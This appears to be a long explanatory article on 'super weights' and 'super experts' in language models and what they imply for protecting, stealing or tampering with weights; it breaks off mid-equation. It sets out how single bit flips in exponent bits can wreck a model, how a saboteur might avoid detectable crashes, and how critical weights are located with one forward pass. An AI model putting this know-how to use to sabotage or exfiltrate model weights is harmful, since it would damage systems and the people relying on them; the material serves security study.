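# How concentrated critical parameters affect the protection, theft and tampering of language models

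## What does it mean to protect, steal or tamper with a model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its code is short and fairly standard. A good model differs from a useless one in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well, and then saves in files. Anyone who obtains these files can run the model if they have enough hardware to load them. Altering the files, or the copy of them in a computer's memory, can change how the model behaves.

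Most individual weights have little effect on a model's output. But in some models, researchers have found a handful that the model needs to produce sensible text at all. A developer might therefore hope to guard only those few, and a thief might hope to steal only them. Whether either hope is reasonable depends on how the model uses its weights and how a computer stores them.

### What a weight file holds

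A weight file consists mostly of large tables of numbers (matrices), each labeled with its place in the model. The file's size is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, so one trillion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 2 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a family of models that anyone can download, has one trillion parameters.

Developers can shrink the file by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits but introduces some rounding error. The successor model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Moonshot AI stores the weights in a 4-bit format and simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it. In the blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. This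 is smaller than the file for a one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, so the number of bytes someone must move depends on the storage format as well as the parameter count.

### Inside one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a design but have different weights. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. A much smaller model is easier to follow, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for LLaMA-3.2-1B, Meta's model with roughly one billion parameters.

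The model first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it out.

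A layer of LLaMA makes two additions to the stream. It starts by normalising the vector, dividing it by its own overall size and rescaling each entry (or channel) by a learned factor. Attention comes next, the step in which each token's position draws on information from earlier positions, and the layer adds the outcome to the stream. Then the layer normalises again and passes the result, $h$, to the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately:

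$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

Two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, each expand the 2,048 numbers to 8,192. The block applies SiLU, a smooth function that lets large positive values through and pushes large negative ones towards zero, to the gate projection's output. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$), so each gate value scales the matching value from the up projection. The down projection reduces the 8,192 products to 2,048 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. *Prox* (2026) describes this as the most widely adopted form of gated feed-forward block, used in models including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral.

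Each of the three matrices in the block holds 2,048 × 8,192 weights, about 16.8 million. In the down projection, the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly product number $j$ feeds into channel $i$ of the stream. If that product is enormous, this one weight can put an enormous number into the stream, which carries it to later layers.

Normalisation makes such numbers less disruptive than they sound. Each layer responds far more to the direction of the incoming vector than to its length, so according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), one coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes. This holds best once the coordinate already dominates the vector. Before then, its growth changes the vector's direction and therefore the input to the next layer.

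### Mixture of experts

Many of the largest models replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, a large set of parallel blocks of which each token uses only a few. In the mechanism that *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes, a small matrix called the router turns the token's vector into one score per expert. The layer keeps the experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into shares that sum to one, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions. Some designs also have shared experts that run for every token.

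The share of parameters used for each token varies between models. Mixtral, whose weights are openly published, uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, so 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters process each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, or 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, which is under 4%. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this mixture-of-experts design the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from its running cost.

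Using only some experts for each token reduces computation but not storage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters at each step but must keep all 47 billion in memory, because any expert may be used for the next token. A thief who wants the whole model must therefore still copy all the weights, and a defender must still protect all of them.

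### How a computer stores one weight

A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five bits give the exponent (the power of two), and ten bits give the mantissa (the digits after the leading 1):

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent}-15} \times \left(1 + \tfrac{\text{mantissa}}{1024}\right)$$

The effect of flipping one bit in a 16-bit number depends on which bit it is. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), a paper on attacks that change stored bits, illustrates this with 0.5, which is stored with sign 0, exponent 14 and mantissa 0. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes it only slightly, to 0.500488, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

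The same thing happens in other common formats, to different degrees. BF16, which Google Brain developed for machine learning, also has 16 bits, but it uses eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, so it covers a far wider range in coarser steps. An 8-bit integer format (INT8) stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share. With a scale factor of 0.01, the stored integer 50 represents 0.5.

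| Format storing 0.5 | Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | last mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| FP16 | lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| FP16 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP16 | highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| BF16 | last mantissa bit | 0.503906 |
| BF16 | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | lowest bit | 0.51 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | highest bit | −0.78 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit is so destructive because that bit is 0 in any floating-point number smaller than 2, and most weights are well below that. For nearly all of them, changing the bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ in FP16 and by 2¹²⁸ in BF16. A sign flip doesn't change the weight's magnitude, and *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) gives this difference as one likely reason why exponent flips do so much harm to language models. If the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, the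 result is infinity or "not a number" and the computation may crash, which is a drawback for a saboteur who wants to stay unnoticed.

Flipping one bit of an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps of the scale, because integers have no exponent. But few quantized models store every parameter as an integer. The BitsAndBytes library, which Guo and colleagues used for their 8-bit tests, keeps biases and normalisation factors in floating point because they take up almost no space, so their exponents remain vulnerable.

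### Telling a working model from a broken one

Researchers mostly use two yardsticks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. If the text has $N$ tokens and the model assigned probability $p_t$ to the token that actually came at position $t$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Uniform guessing over Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 160,000. A damaged model can do even worse by assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

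The other measure is accuracy on a test, which has to be compared with chance, the score that guessing would earn. Chance is 25% on MMLU, a four-choice exam across 57 subjects, and 50% on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful once accuracy falls below chance. Accuracy can fall to near zero because their scoring requires an exact match with the right answer, and a model that outputs gibberish does not name any of the options.

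### Confidentiality, integrity and three quantities

Stealing a model's weights breaches their confidentiality, and tampering with them breaches their integrity. The *information security* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which takes its definitions from federal law, defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Copying the file leaves the original working exactly as before, while an attacker can change a weight without copying anything. The weights of an openly published model are not confidential, but a company that runs the model still needs the weights in its servers' memory to match the ones the developer released.

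Developers of closed models worry about theft because many of their safeguards are not part of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, lists monitoring and access restrictions among the measures that stop people from misusing a model through its official interface. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids both. The strategy therefore includes security against theft, such as limiting how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval.

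Protection, theft and tampering each raise a different question. For protection, it is how much of a model a developer must hide, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read), to make the remainder useless to whoever gets it. For theft, it is how much a thief must copy to get a working model. For tampering, it is how much a defender must check to be sure of catching a harmful change, and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can cover every bit at once. The critical parameters, those whose removal or alteration changes the model far more than a typical parameter's would, are not necessarily the answer to all three questions.

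### Necessary and sufficient parameters

That answer conflates two properties. A set of parameters is necessary if the model fails when they are removed and everything else stays in place. It is sufficient if those parameters alone give a working model. A single 16-bit weight may be necessary to a one-trillion-parameter model, but someone who holds only that weight has two bytes out of 2 terabytes, which is not a working model.

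Researchers can test whether a parameter is critical by setting it to zero, running the model and measuring the damage. If the model fails, a stolen copy needs that parameter too, but the test doesn't show how many others it needs. The failure is also some evidence that a developer could protect the model by hiding the parameter's value. However, the test only shows that the model fails when the parameter is zero, and a thief who has all the other parameters might find a different value that works.

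A saboteur can also tamper with a weight by changing it to a value other than zero. Suppose that deleting an FP16 weight of 0.01 makes no visible difference. Flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 655, which might wreck the layer, and the deletion test would not reveal this. A list of the weights a model cannot lose may therefore omit many that an attacker can exploit.

Two files can also contain the same model even if almost none of their numbers match. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

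### Why one would expect redundancy

Without experimental evidence, it would be reasonable to guess that no single weight matters much. Guo and colleagues report that researchers expected language models to be robust because of their scale, modularity and redundancy. Quantization also supports this guess, since going from 16 bits to 4 changes nearly every weight and the model can still work well, particularly when it has been trained for the change. So does the mixture-of-experts design, which leaves most parameters unused for any given token.

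Each number that the down projection of LLaMA-3.2-1B adds to the residual stream is a sum of 8,192 terms. If those terms are independent, vary around zero and have similar sizes, deleting one changes the sum by about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 1.1%, of its typical magnitude. By this rough estimate, the deletion should have no visible effect on the model's text, because the error is small and affects only one of 2,048 channels in one of many layers.

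The assumption of similar sizes can fail. In the second layer of this same model, Mao and colleagues found that a few channels in the feed-forward block's output for the first token are much larger than the others. Their magnitudes can reach about 400, although the largest input to the block is only around 8.8. Deleting a single weight that carries such a value into the stream has an effect well above 1%. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports catastrophic degradation in all five models in which previously published super weights were zeroed. Super weights are single parameters whose removal destroys a model's ability to produce coherent text.

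## Can a single weight decide whether a language model works?

Meta's first-generation Llama-7B has about seven billion parameters, but setting one particular parameter to zero makes it write gibberish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported this result from work at Apple in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and named such parameters super weights. They found one to six super weights in each of nine openly available models.

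### Outliers before the super weight

Researchers already knew that a few of the numbers in a transformer are far larger than the rest. Some are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, and others are weights, which stay the same from text to text. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features, channels whose activations are large for many tokens at once, and showed that compression has to preserve them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier groups who zeroed outlier weights in the normalisation step of GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B and saw performance collapse. So critical weights can also occur outside the down projection.

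Sun and colleagues studied a rarer kind of activation. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest reaches 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A short text produces at most four massive activations among the about 40,000 activations in a layer's output. They occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in one early layer and keep nearly the same value until the last few layers.

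To find out whether the model uses these massive activations, Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity went to infinity, and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no damage. Replacing the massive activations with their average over 100 texts also did no damage, leaving perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model evidently needs these values but gets almost no information about the text from them. They resemble a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

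This left open which part of the model produces them. Yu and colleagues traced them to single weights, which they call super weights. They call the activation a super weight produces a super activation.

### One weight against 7,000

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight in one copy of Llama-7B. In another copy, they kept the super weight and zeroed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and C4 (web pages), and accuracy on seven tests of reading, science and common sense.

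| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 73.51% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 69.88% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 0.52% | 1,211.11 | 763.65 |

Removing the super weight lowered the model's average accuracy by 35 percentage points, while removing 7,000 large weights lowered it by less than one. Size alone therefore does not make a weight critical.

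The paper's summary slightly overstates this result. According to the introduction, accuracy falls effectively to zero, but the damaged model's average across these tests was slightly above the roughly 30% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell almost to zero only on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage without offering any options, so guessing would score close to zero. The abstract also gives the rise in perplexity as three orders of magnitude, but for Llama-7B it was 214-fold on WikiText-2 and 108-fold on C4, which is closer to two.

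Changing the weight's value does much less harm than deleting it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0 to 3, and Llama-7B's average accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the original for factors between roughly 0.5 and 3. The best factor raised accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51%. Three other models gained 0.1 points or less, and chance could explain gains that small because the researchers chose each factor by its score on the same tests. It seems that the weight must be large for the model to work well, but its exact value matters little.

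### From the first token to the output

The super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large number, which the feed-forward block of one early layer produces at the first token of a text. Attention at the first token can draw only on that token, since no others come before it. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the large number arises because attention then applies the same linear transformation whatever the prompt, which turns the token's vector towards a direction to which the feed-forward block responds very strongly.

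The outputs of the gate and up projections both grow as the vector lines up with that direction, so their product grows roughly with the square of the alignment. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary set off the effect when they come first. Full stops and line breaks can also set it off later in a text, because parts of the attention step process them almost as if they stood alone.

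The large number then reaches the down projection. If $X_{ik}$ is the $k$-th input to the down projection at token $i$, and $W_{jk}$ is the weight that connects this input to channel $j$ of the residual stream, the block adds

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk}$$

to that channel. In Llama-7B the sum has about 11,000 terms. Suppose that a typical term is 0.002 in size, with a random sign. The terms then largely cancel and add up to something like 0.2. If one input is 300 and its weight is 2, that single term is 600 and the others no longer matter. (These figures are only an illustration.) In this situation $Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik}W_{jk}$ for one particular $k$, and the weight $W_{jk}$ is the super weight.

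Apple's published list puts the super weight of Llama2-7B where input 7,890 meets channel 2,533. Sun and colleagues had already found massive activations in that channel of the model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), which follows the signal forwards through the block, describes a "super neuron" in the same model, with the index 7,890, whose large output passes through a few strong weights into channels such as 2,533. The match is incomplete, because Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in channel 1,415, for which Apple lists no super weight.

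To check whether the shared location was a coincidence, Yu and colleagues deleted the weight in Llama-7B and measured the super activation again. The super activation shrank by 75%, so the weight causes most of it, but the remaining quarter must come from somewhere else.

The residual stream then carries the super activation through the later layers. Yu and colleagues describe its value as exactly the same for every prompt, but Sun and colleagues measured a small variation. Over 100 texts, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of the mean.

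These massive activations cause later layers to direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them, a pattern known as an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the one where the massive activation emerges. Mao and colleagues could switch the massive activation in LLaMA-3.2-1B on and off by changing one channel of the first token's vector just before the feed-forward block. Switching it off reduced the first token's share of attention in the next layer from about 89% to about 46%.

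Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks remained in models that had stopped working after a super weight was deleted. They had expected a connection between deleting the weight and losing the sinks, but the loss of sinks cannot be the whole explanation for the collapse. The sinks may survive because a super activation reduced to a quarter of its size is still far larger than an ordinary activation, and normalisation hides much of the difference in size.

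Deleting Llama-7B's super weight shifted its output towards what Yu and colleagues call stopwords, very common tokens that carry little meaning. Averaged over 500 prompts, the deletion roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a full stop about fivefold and a comma about tenfold. Words with more content became less likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, its top choice was "the" at only 9.0%, so its predictions had also become less certain.

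Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, one of the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, shifted towards stopwords in the same way. But nobody has yet worked out how a large number in one channel leads to a preference for content words many layers later. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a short review of the paper by the chip company Graphcore's research team, also notes that the paper doesn't explain this.

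### Finding a super weight with one forward pass

Testing every weight in Llama-7B by deletion would take about seven billion trials. The equation for $Y_{ij}$ allows a much shorter search, because a super weight can be located from the inputs and outputs of the down projection. Yu and colleagues run the model once on any prompt and record, for every layer, the largest input to the down projection and the largest output from it. In Llama-7B, both spike in the same layer. The position of the input spike gives $k$ and the position of the output spike gives $j$, which together identify one weight. The researchers then zero that weight and repeat the search until no very large activations remain.

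The search needs no training data or test questions, but it assumes that a critical weight works by producing a spike at the down projection. Apple's counts therefore leave out any weights that a model needs for other reasons, such as the outliers that earlier groups had found in the normalisation step.

| Model | Super weights | Layers, counted from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | both in 2 |
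| Llama-30B | 3 | two in 3, one in 10 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama2-13B | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | both in 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | three in 2, three in 4 |

Most of the super weights in the table are in early layers, but one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32, which contradicts Yu and colleagues' statement that they always lie in an early layer. When a model has several super weights, they tend to write to the same channels. All four in OLMo-7B write to a single channel, as do all three in Llama-30B. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has six, which connect one input in each of two layers to the same three channels.

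The positions also stay the same after some further training. Yu and colleagues checked versions of Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B that their developers had trained to follow instructions, and found the super weights in the same places as in the original models. Anyone who finds them in an openly published model therefore has a good idea of where to look in models derived from it.

The largest model in the table, Llama-30B, has only about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

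### How much of the damage runs through the super activation

If a super weight matters only because it produces a super activation, restoring that activation after removing the weight should repair the model. Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B by zeroing the super weight, restoring the super activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears, and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

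The repair raised average accuracy from 35.14% to 50.09% (49.94% in the paper's text, 50.09% in its table), still 20 points below the intact model. According to the paper, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

That share may be too high. The repaired model's scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag (56.93%) and Winogrande (70.01%), but are well below them on the other five. Two exact matches would be a surprising coincidence, and a copying error in the table seems at least as likely. Without those two tests, the recovered share is about 31%.

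Perplexity recovered even less. It fell from 1,211 to 721 on WikiText-2, where the intact model scores 5.67, and from 764 to 476 on C4, where the intact model scores 7.08. On a logarithmic scale, which suits an exponential measure like perplexity, the repair undid only about 10% of the damage on each dataset.

This result is compatible with the earlier test by Sun and colleagues, in which fixed values could replace the massive activations without hurting the model's performance, because that test left every weight in place. A super weight multiplies its input at every token in the text, not only at the one where the super activation appears. Deleting it changes that channel at every token, and restoring one activation corrects only one of those changes. Graphcore Research interprets the result in much the same way and concludes that the weight also acts through other activations, in ways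 that are still unknown.

So the model needs the super activation, but the activation alone can't replace the weight. This test, like any deletion test, doesn't show whether changing the remaining weights could make up for the loss.

### Repeating the deletion on other models

Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models but give full accuracy and perplexity figures after deletion only for Llama-7B. In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag of Amazon Web Services partly filled this gap in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They measured five models before and after zeroing weights at positions reported by Yu and colleagues. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions with four options (chance is 25%), and Winogrande questions have two options (chance is 50%).

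| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

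Perplexity rose sharply in all five models. The two OLMo models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so after losing two weights each, they predicted text about as badly as uniform guessing would. This strongly supports the original finding because a separate team obtained it on several model families, in most cases with larger effects than Yu and colleagues reported for Llama-7B. The paper credits Yu and colleagues with the weight positions for Llama-3-8B, but their published table does not include that model, so the origin of that row is unclear. The Amazon team also zeroed the largest weights in five more models, with almost no effect.

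OLMo-7B is the exception. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. It kept almost three quarters of its original margin over random guessing, while OLMo-1B kept about 6%.

The two measures can diverge because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives the right token, while the accuracy score here depends only on how the model ranks the answers. Subramanian and colleagues score ARC-Easy by computing the model's perplexity on each of the four answers and counting the lowest as its choice. Suppose each answer is one token long, and a model gives the right one a probability of 1 in 100 and each wrong one 1 in 1,000. If damage makes all four a thousand times less likely, the model's perplexity on the right answer rises from 100 to 100,000, but that answer still ranks first, so the accuracy score stays the same.

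That explains how accuracy can survive, but not why it survived only in OLMo-7B. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to absorb the damage. Size can't be the whole reason, because accuracy fell to chance in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are at least as large. The replication also zeroed only two of the four super weights that Apple lists for OLMo-7B. The other two write to the same channel and may have preserved something the model needs to rank answers. Zeroing all four would be a simple way to check.

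Whether a damaged model still "works" depends partly on the task. OLMo-7B with two weights missing is useless for writing text but can still choose among answers it is given. Someone who tested a model only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of the damage.

### Do the same weights stand out for every text?

Yu and colleagues locate super weights with a single prompt, so a different prompt might have led them to different weights. To test this, Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2 and recorded which positions in the down projections produced the largest spikes for each passage.

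Of the more than 250 million we ​​ights in OLMo-1B's down projections, nine positions stood out in all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent position stood out in 63.3% of them, and only 58 positions stood out in any passage. The set had settled after about 100 passages. These spikes therefore come from the trained model rather than the wording of a particular text, although the test covers only one small model and one source of text.

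Subramanian and colleagues' nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12 of OLMo-1B's 16 layers, while Apple lists only two super weights for the model, both in layer 1. Evidently, a position can produce a large spike on every text without Yu and colleagues' search counting it as a super weight. Zeroing two weights was enough to reduce OLMo-1B to chance performance, but Subramanian and colleagues do not report deleting the nine one at a time, so it is not known how many of them the model needs.

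## Do all language models have such weights?

Some models may have no single essential weight, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears because researchers have chosen which weights to delete in different ways. A model that still works after some weights are deleted may depend on others that were left in place.

### Five models that survived

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* covers the five models that collapsed and five others in which zeroing two weights made almost no difference.

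| Model | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% | 73.3% → 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% | 69.4% → 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% | 60.9% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% | 62.7% → 63.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% | 75.9% → 76.0% |

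In these five, Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights by size, zeroing the two largest in the down projections. The weights that wrecked the other models came from a search for activation spikes. (On the two OLMo models the paper contradicts itself: its methods section mentions a ranking by size, its results the positions from Yu and colleagues.)

A large weight has little effect if it multiplies an ordinary number. Yu and colleagues showed this by deleting 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B, and the five null results mostly repeat that control on newer models. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did nothing, even though they are larger (1.20) than the largest in OLMo-1B (0.83).

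So size is a poor guide to critical weights, but the five models may still have some. The paper concludes in its abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but is more careful in its appendix, where it acknowledges that a search for spikes may find weights that a ranking by size misses.

Such a search exists for one of the five. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, applied Yu and colleagues' method to Llama-3.2-1B and found four super weights. All four are in the model's second layer, and each connects input 1,417 to a different channel. When the researchers set all four to zero, the model answered a simple equation by repeating the same word fragments. Setting random weights to zero left its answer intact.

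The two results almost certainly concern different weights, so they do not conflict. Subramanian and colleagues do not list the positions they zeroed, but perplexity stayed at 11.96, which would be odd if they had zeroed the weights that carry the spike. The evidence for the positive result is also weak, because Su and colleagues print only one damaged answer for this model and give no test scores. They also deleted all four weights at once, so perhaps no single one is critical.

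Llama-3.1-8B probably has super weights too, since the closely related Llama-3-8B collapsed when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed three of its super weights. The question is open for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, although one forward pass and a few deletions per model would provide much of the evidence needed to answer it.

### Critical experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a critical weight could matter only when the router sends the right token to its expert. Su and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University, the Chinese company Meituan and elsewhere, looked first for critical experts. They recorded $a_{l,e}$, the largest output from the down projection of expert $e$ in layer $l$, and called an expert a super expert if

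$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad l \in L$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the value that only the top 0.5% of experts exceed, $a_{\max}$ is the largest output of any expert, and $L$ is the set of layers in which massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba with about 30 billion parameters, three experts produced outputs of 744, 540 and 430, and the next largest was 63.5. Because the gap is so wide, the researchers identified the same three experts with every combination of cut-offs they tried.

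They then made each model skip its super experts whenever the router chose them. The maths scores in the table are from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, except DeepSeek-R1's, which is from the harder MATH-500.

| Model | Super experts | WikiText-2 perplexity | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 37.8% → 9.8% |
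| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 57.3% → 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 97.6% → 4.0% |

Skipping the same number of random experts changed perplexity by at most 0.03.

This damage looks different from the collapse in models without experts, where perplexity reached the thousands. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, yet its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 79% to zero. OLMo-7B, by contrast, kept a fair score on multiple-choice questions despite a severe rise in perplexity.

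A likely reason is that perplexity is measured by giving the model the correct preceding text for each prediction, so one wrong prediction does not affect the next. When a model reasons through a problem, it builds on its own output, and a few bad tokens can send it into a loop. Su and colleagues found that on MATH-500, the damaged models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit in nearly every answer.

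The comparison with random experts is harder to interpret for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which run for every token, and a random draw would seldom pick one. Part of the difference may arise because those five run much more often.

The same three super experts stood out in four published versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the base model to versions with further training, and on English, Chinese, mathematics and program code. A large output alone does not make an expert critical. Three experts in Qwen3's last layer also produce unusually large outputs, but skipping them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

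### Three weights instead of three experts

Skipping three experts in Qwen3 disables about 14 million parameters, or 0.046% of the model, according to *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a post on the company blog of Ceramic AI. Three single weights would be 0.00000001% of the model. Wesel wanted to know whether deleting so few weights could do similar harm, so he adapted Apple's search to cover every expert in several open models. A weight became a candidate if both the input and output of its down projection exceeded 50 at the matching positions.

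All four models in Wesel's sample had candidate critical weights. When he zeroed them, only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text, and its critical weights lay in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had found. The other three models' scores on 570 MMLU questions did not fall significantly. Some spikes appeared only with Apple's demonstration prompt and vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts, so using a single prompt to find critical weights is less reliable in these models than it seems to be in OLMo-1B.

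Wesel's samples of gibberish call for some caution, because he generated them at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the choice of each token far more random than usual. At ordinary settings, the damaged Qwen3 often ended its reply immediately. It also scored above chance on MMLU, where Wesel compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

The appendix by Su and colleagues supports the main finding. They located three weights in Qwen3's super experts, all writing to channel 940, and deleting them made the model repeat "Wait, no, that's not" without solving a simple equation. Su and colleagues argue that the weights help a model recognise where to stop, since damaged models kept generating text. But Wesel measured the opposite effect in Qwen3, where deletion made the marker that ends a message more likely.

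Wesel attributes Qwen3's fragility to how its developers applied load balancing, a training penalty that discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Developers often compute this penalty separately on each small portion of a training batch. Qwen3's developers computed it over the whole batch, so the router could favour a few experts within a portion as long as usage evened out across the batch. He suggests that this let experts specialise more and left the model with less duplicated knowledge to fall back on. He did not test the idea, which would require training large models with each version of the penalty.

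Load balancing may not matter, however. In Qwen3, the router strongly favours the super experts for the first token and spreads other tokens fairly evenly. An expert that matters mainly for one token per text receives little of the traffic, so a penalty on uneven traffic may barely affect it under either load-balancing scheme. Su and colleagues also found super experts in Mixtral and DeepSeek models. If load balancing does matter, it may determine whether the critical function is concentrated in one weight or spread across an expert.

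Wesel's negative results also have a narrow scope. After he removed the candidates, large spikes remained at either the input or the output of some down projections, but not both. He suspects these spikes originate elsewhere in the model, where this search would not find their source.

### Why one token triggers so much

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, a paper from May 2026, traces the concentration back to the attention step. There, each position receives a weighted average of vectors from itself and the positions before it. The first token has nothing to average with. If a later token averages $n$ independent vectors equally, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the result has variance

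$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

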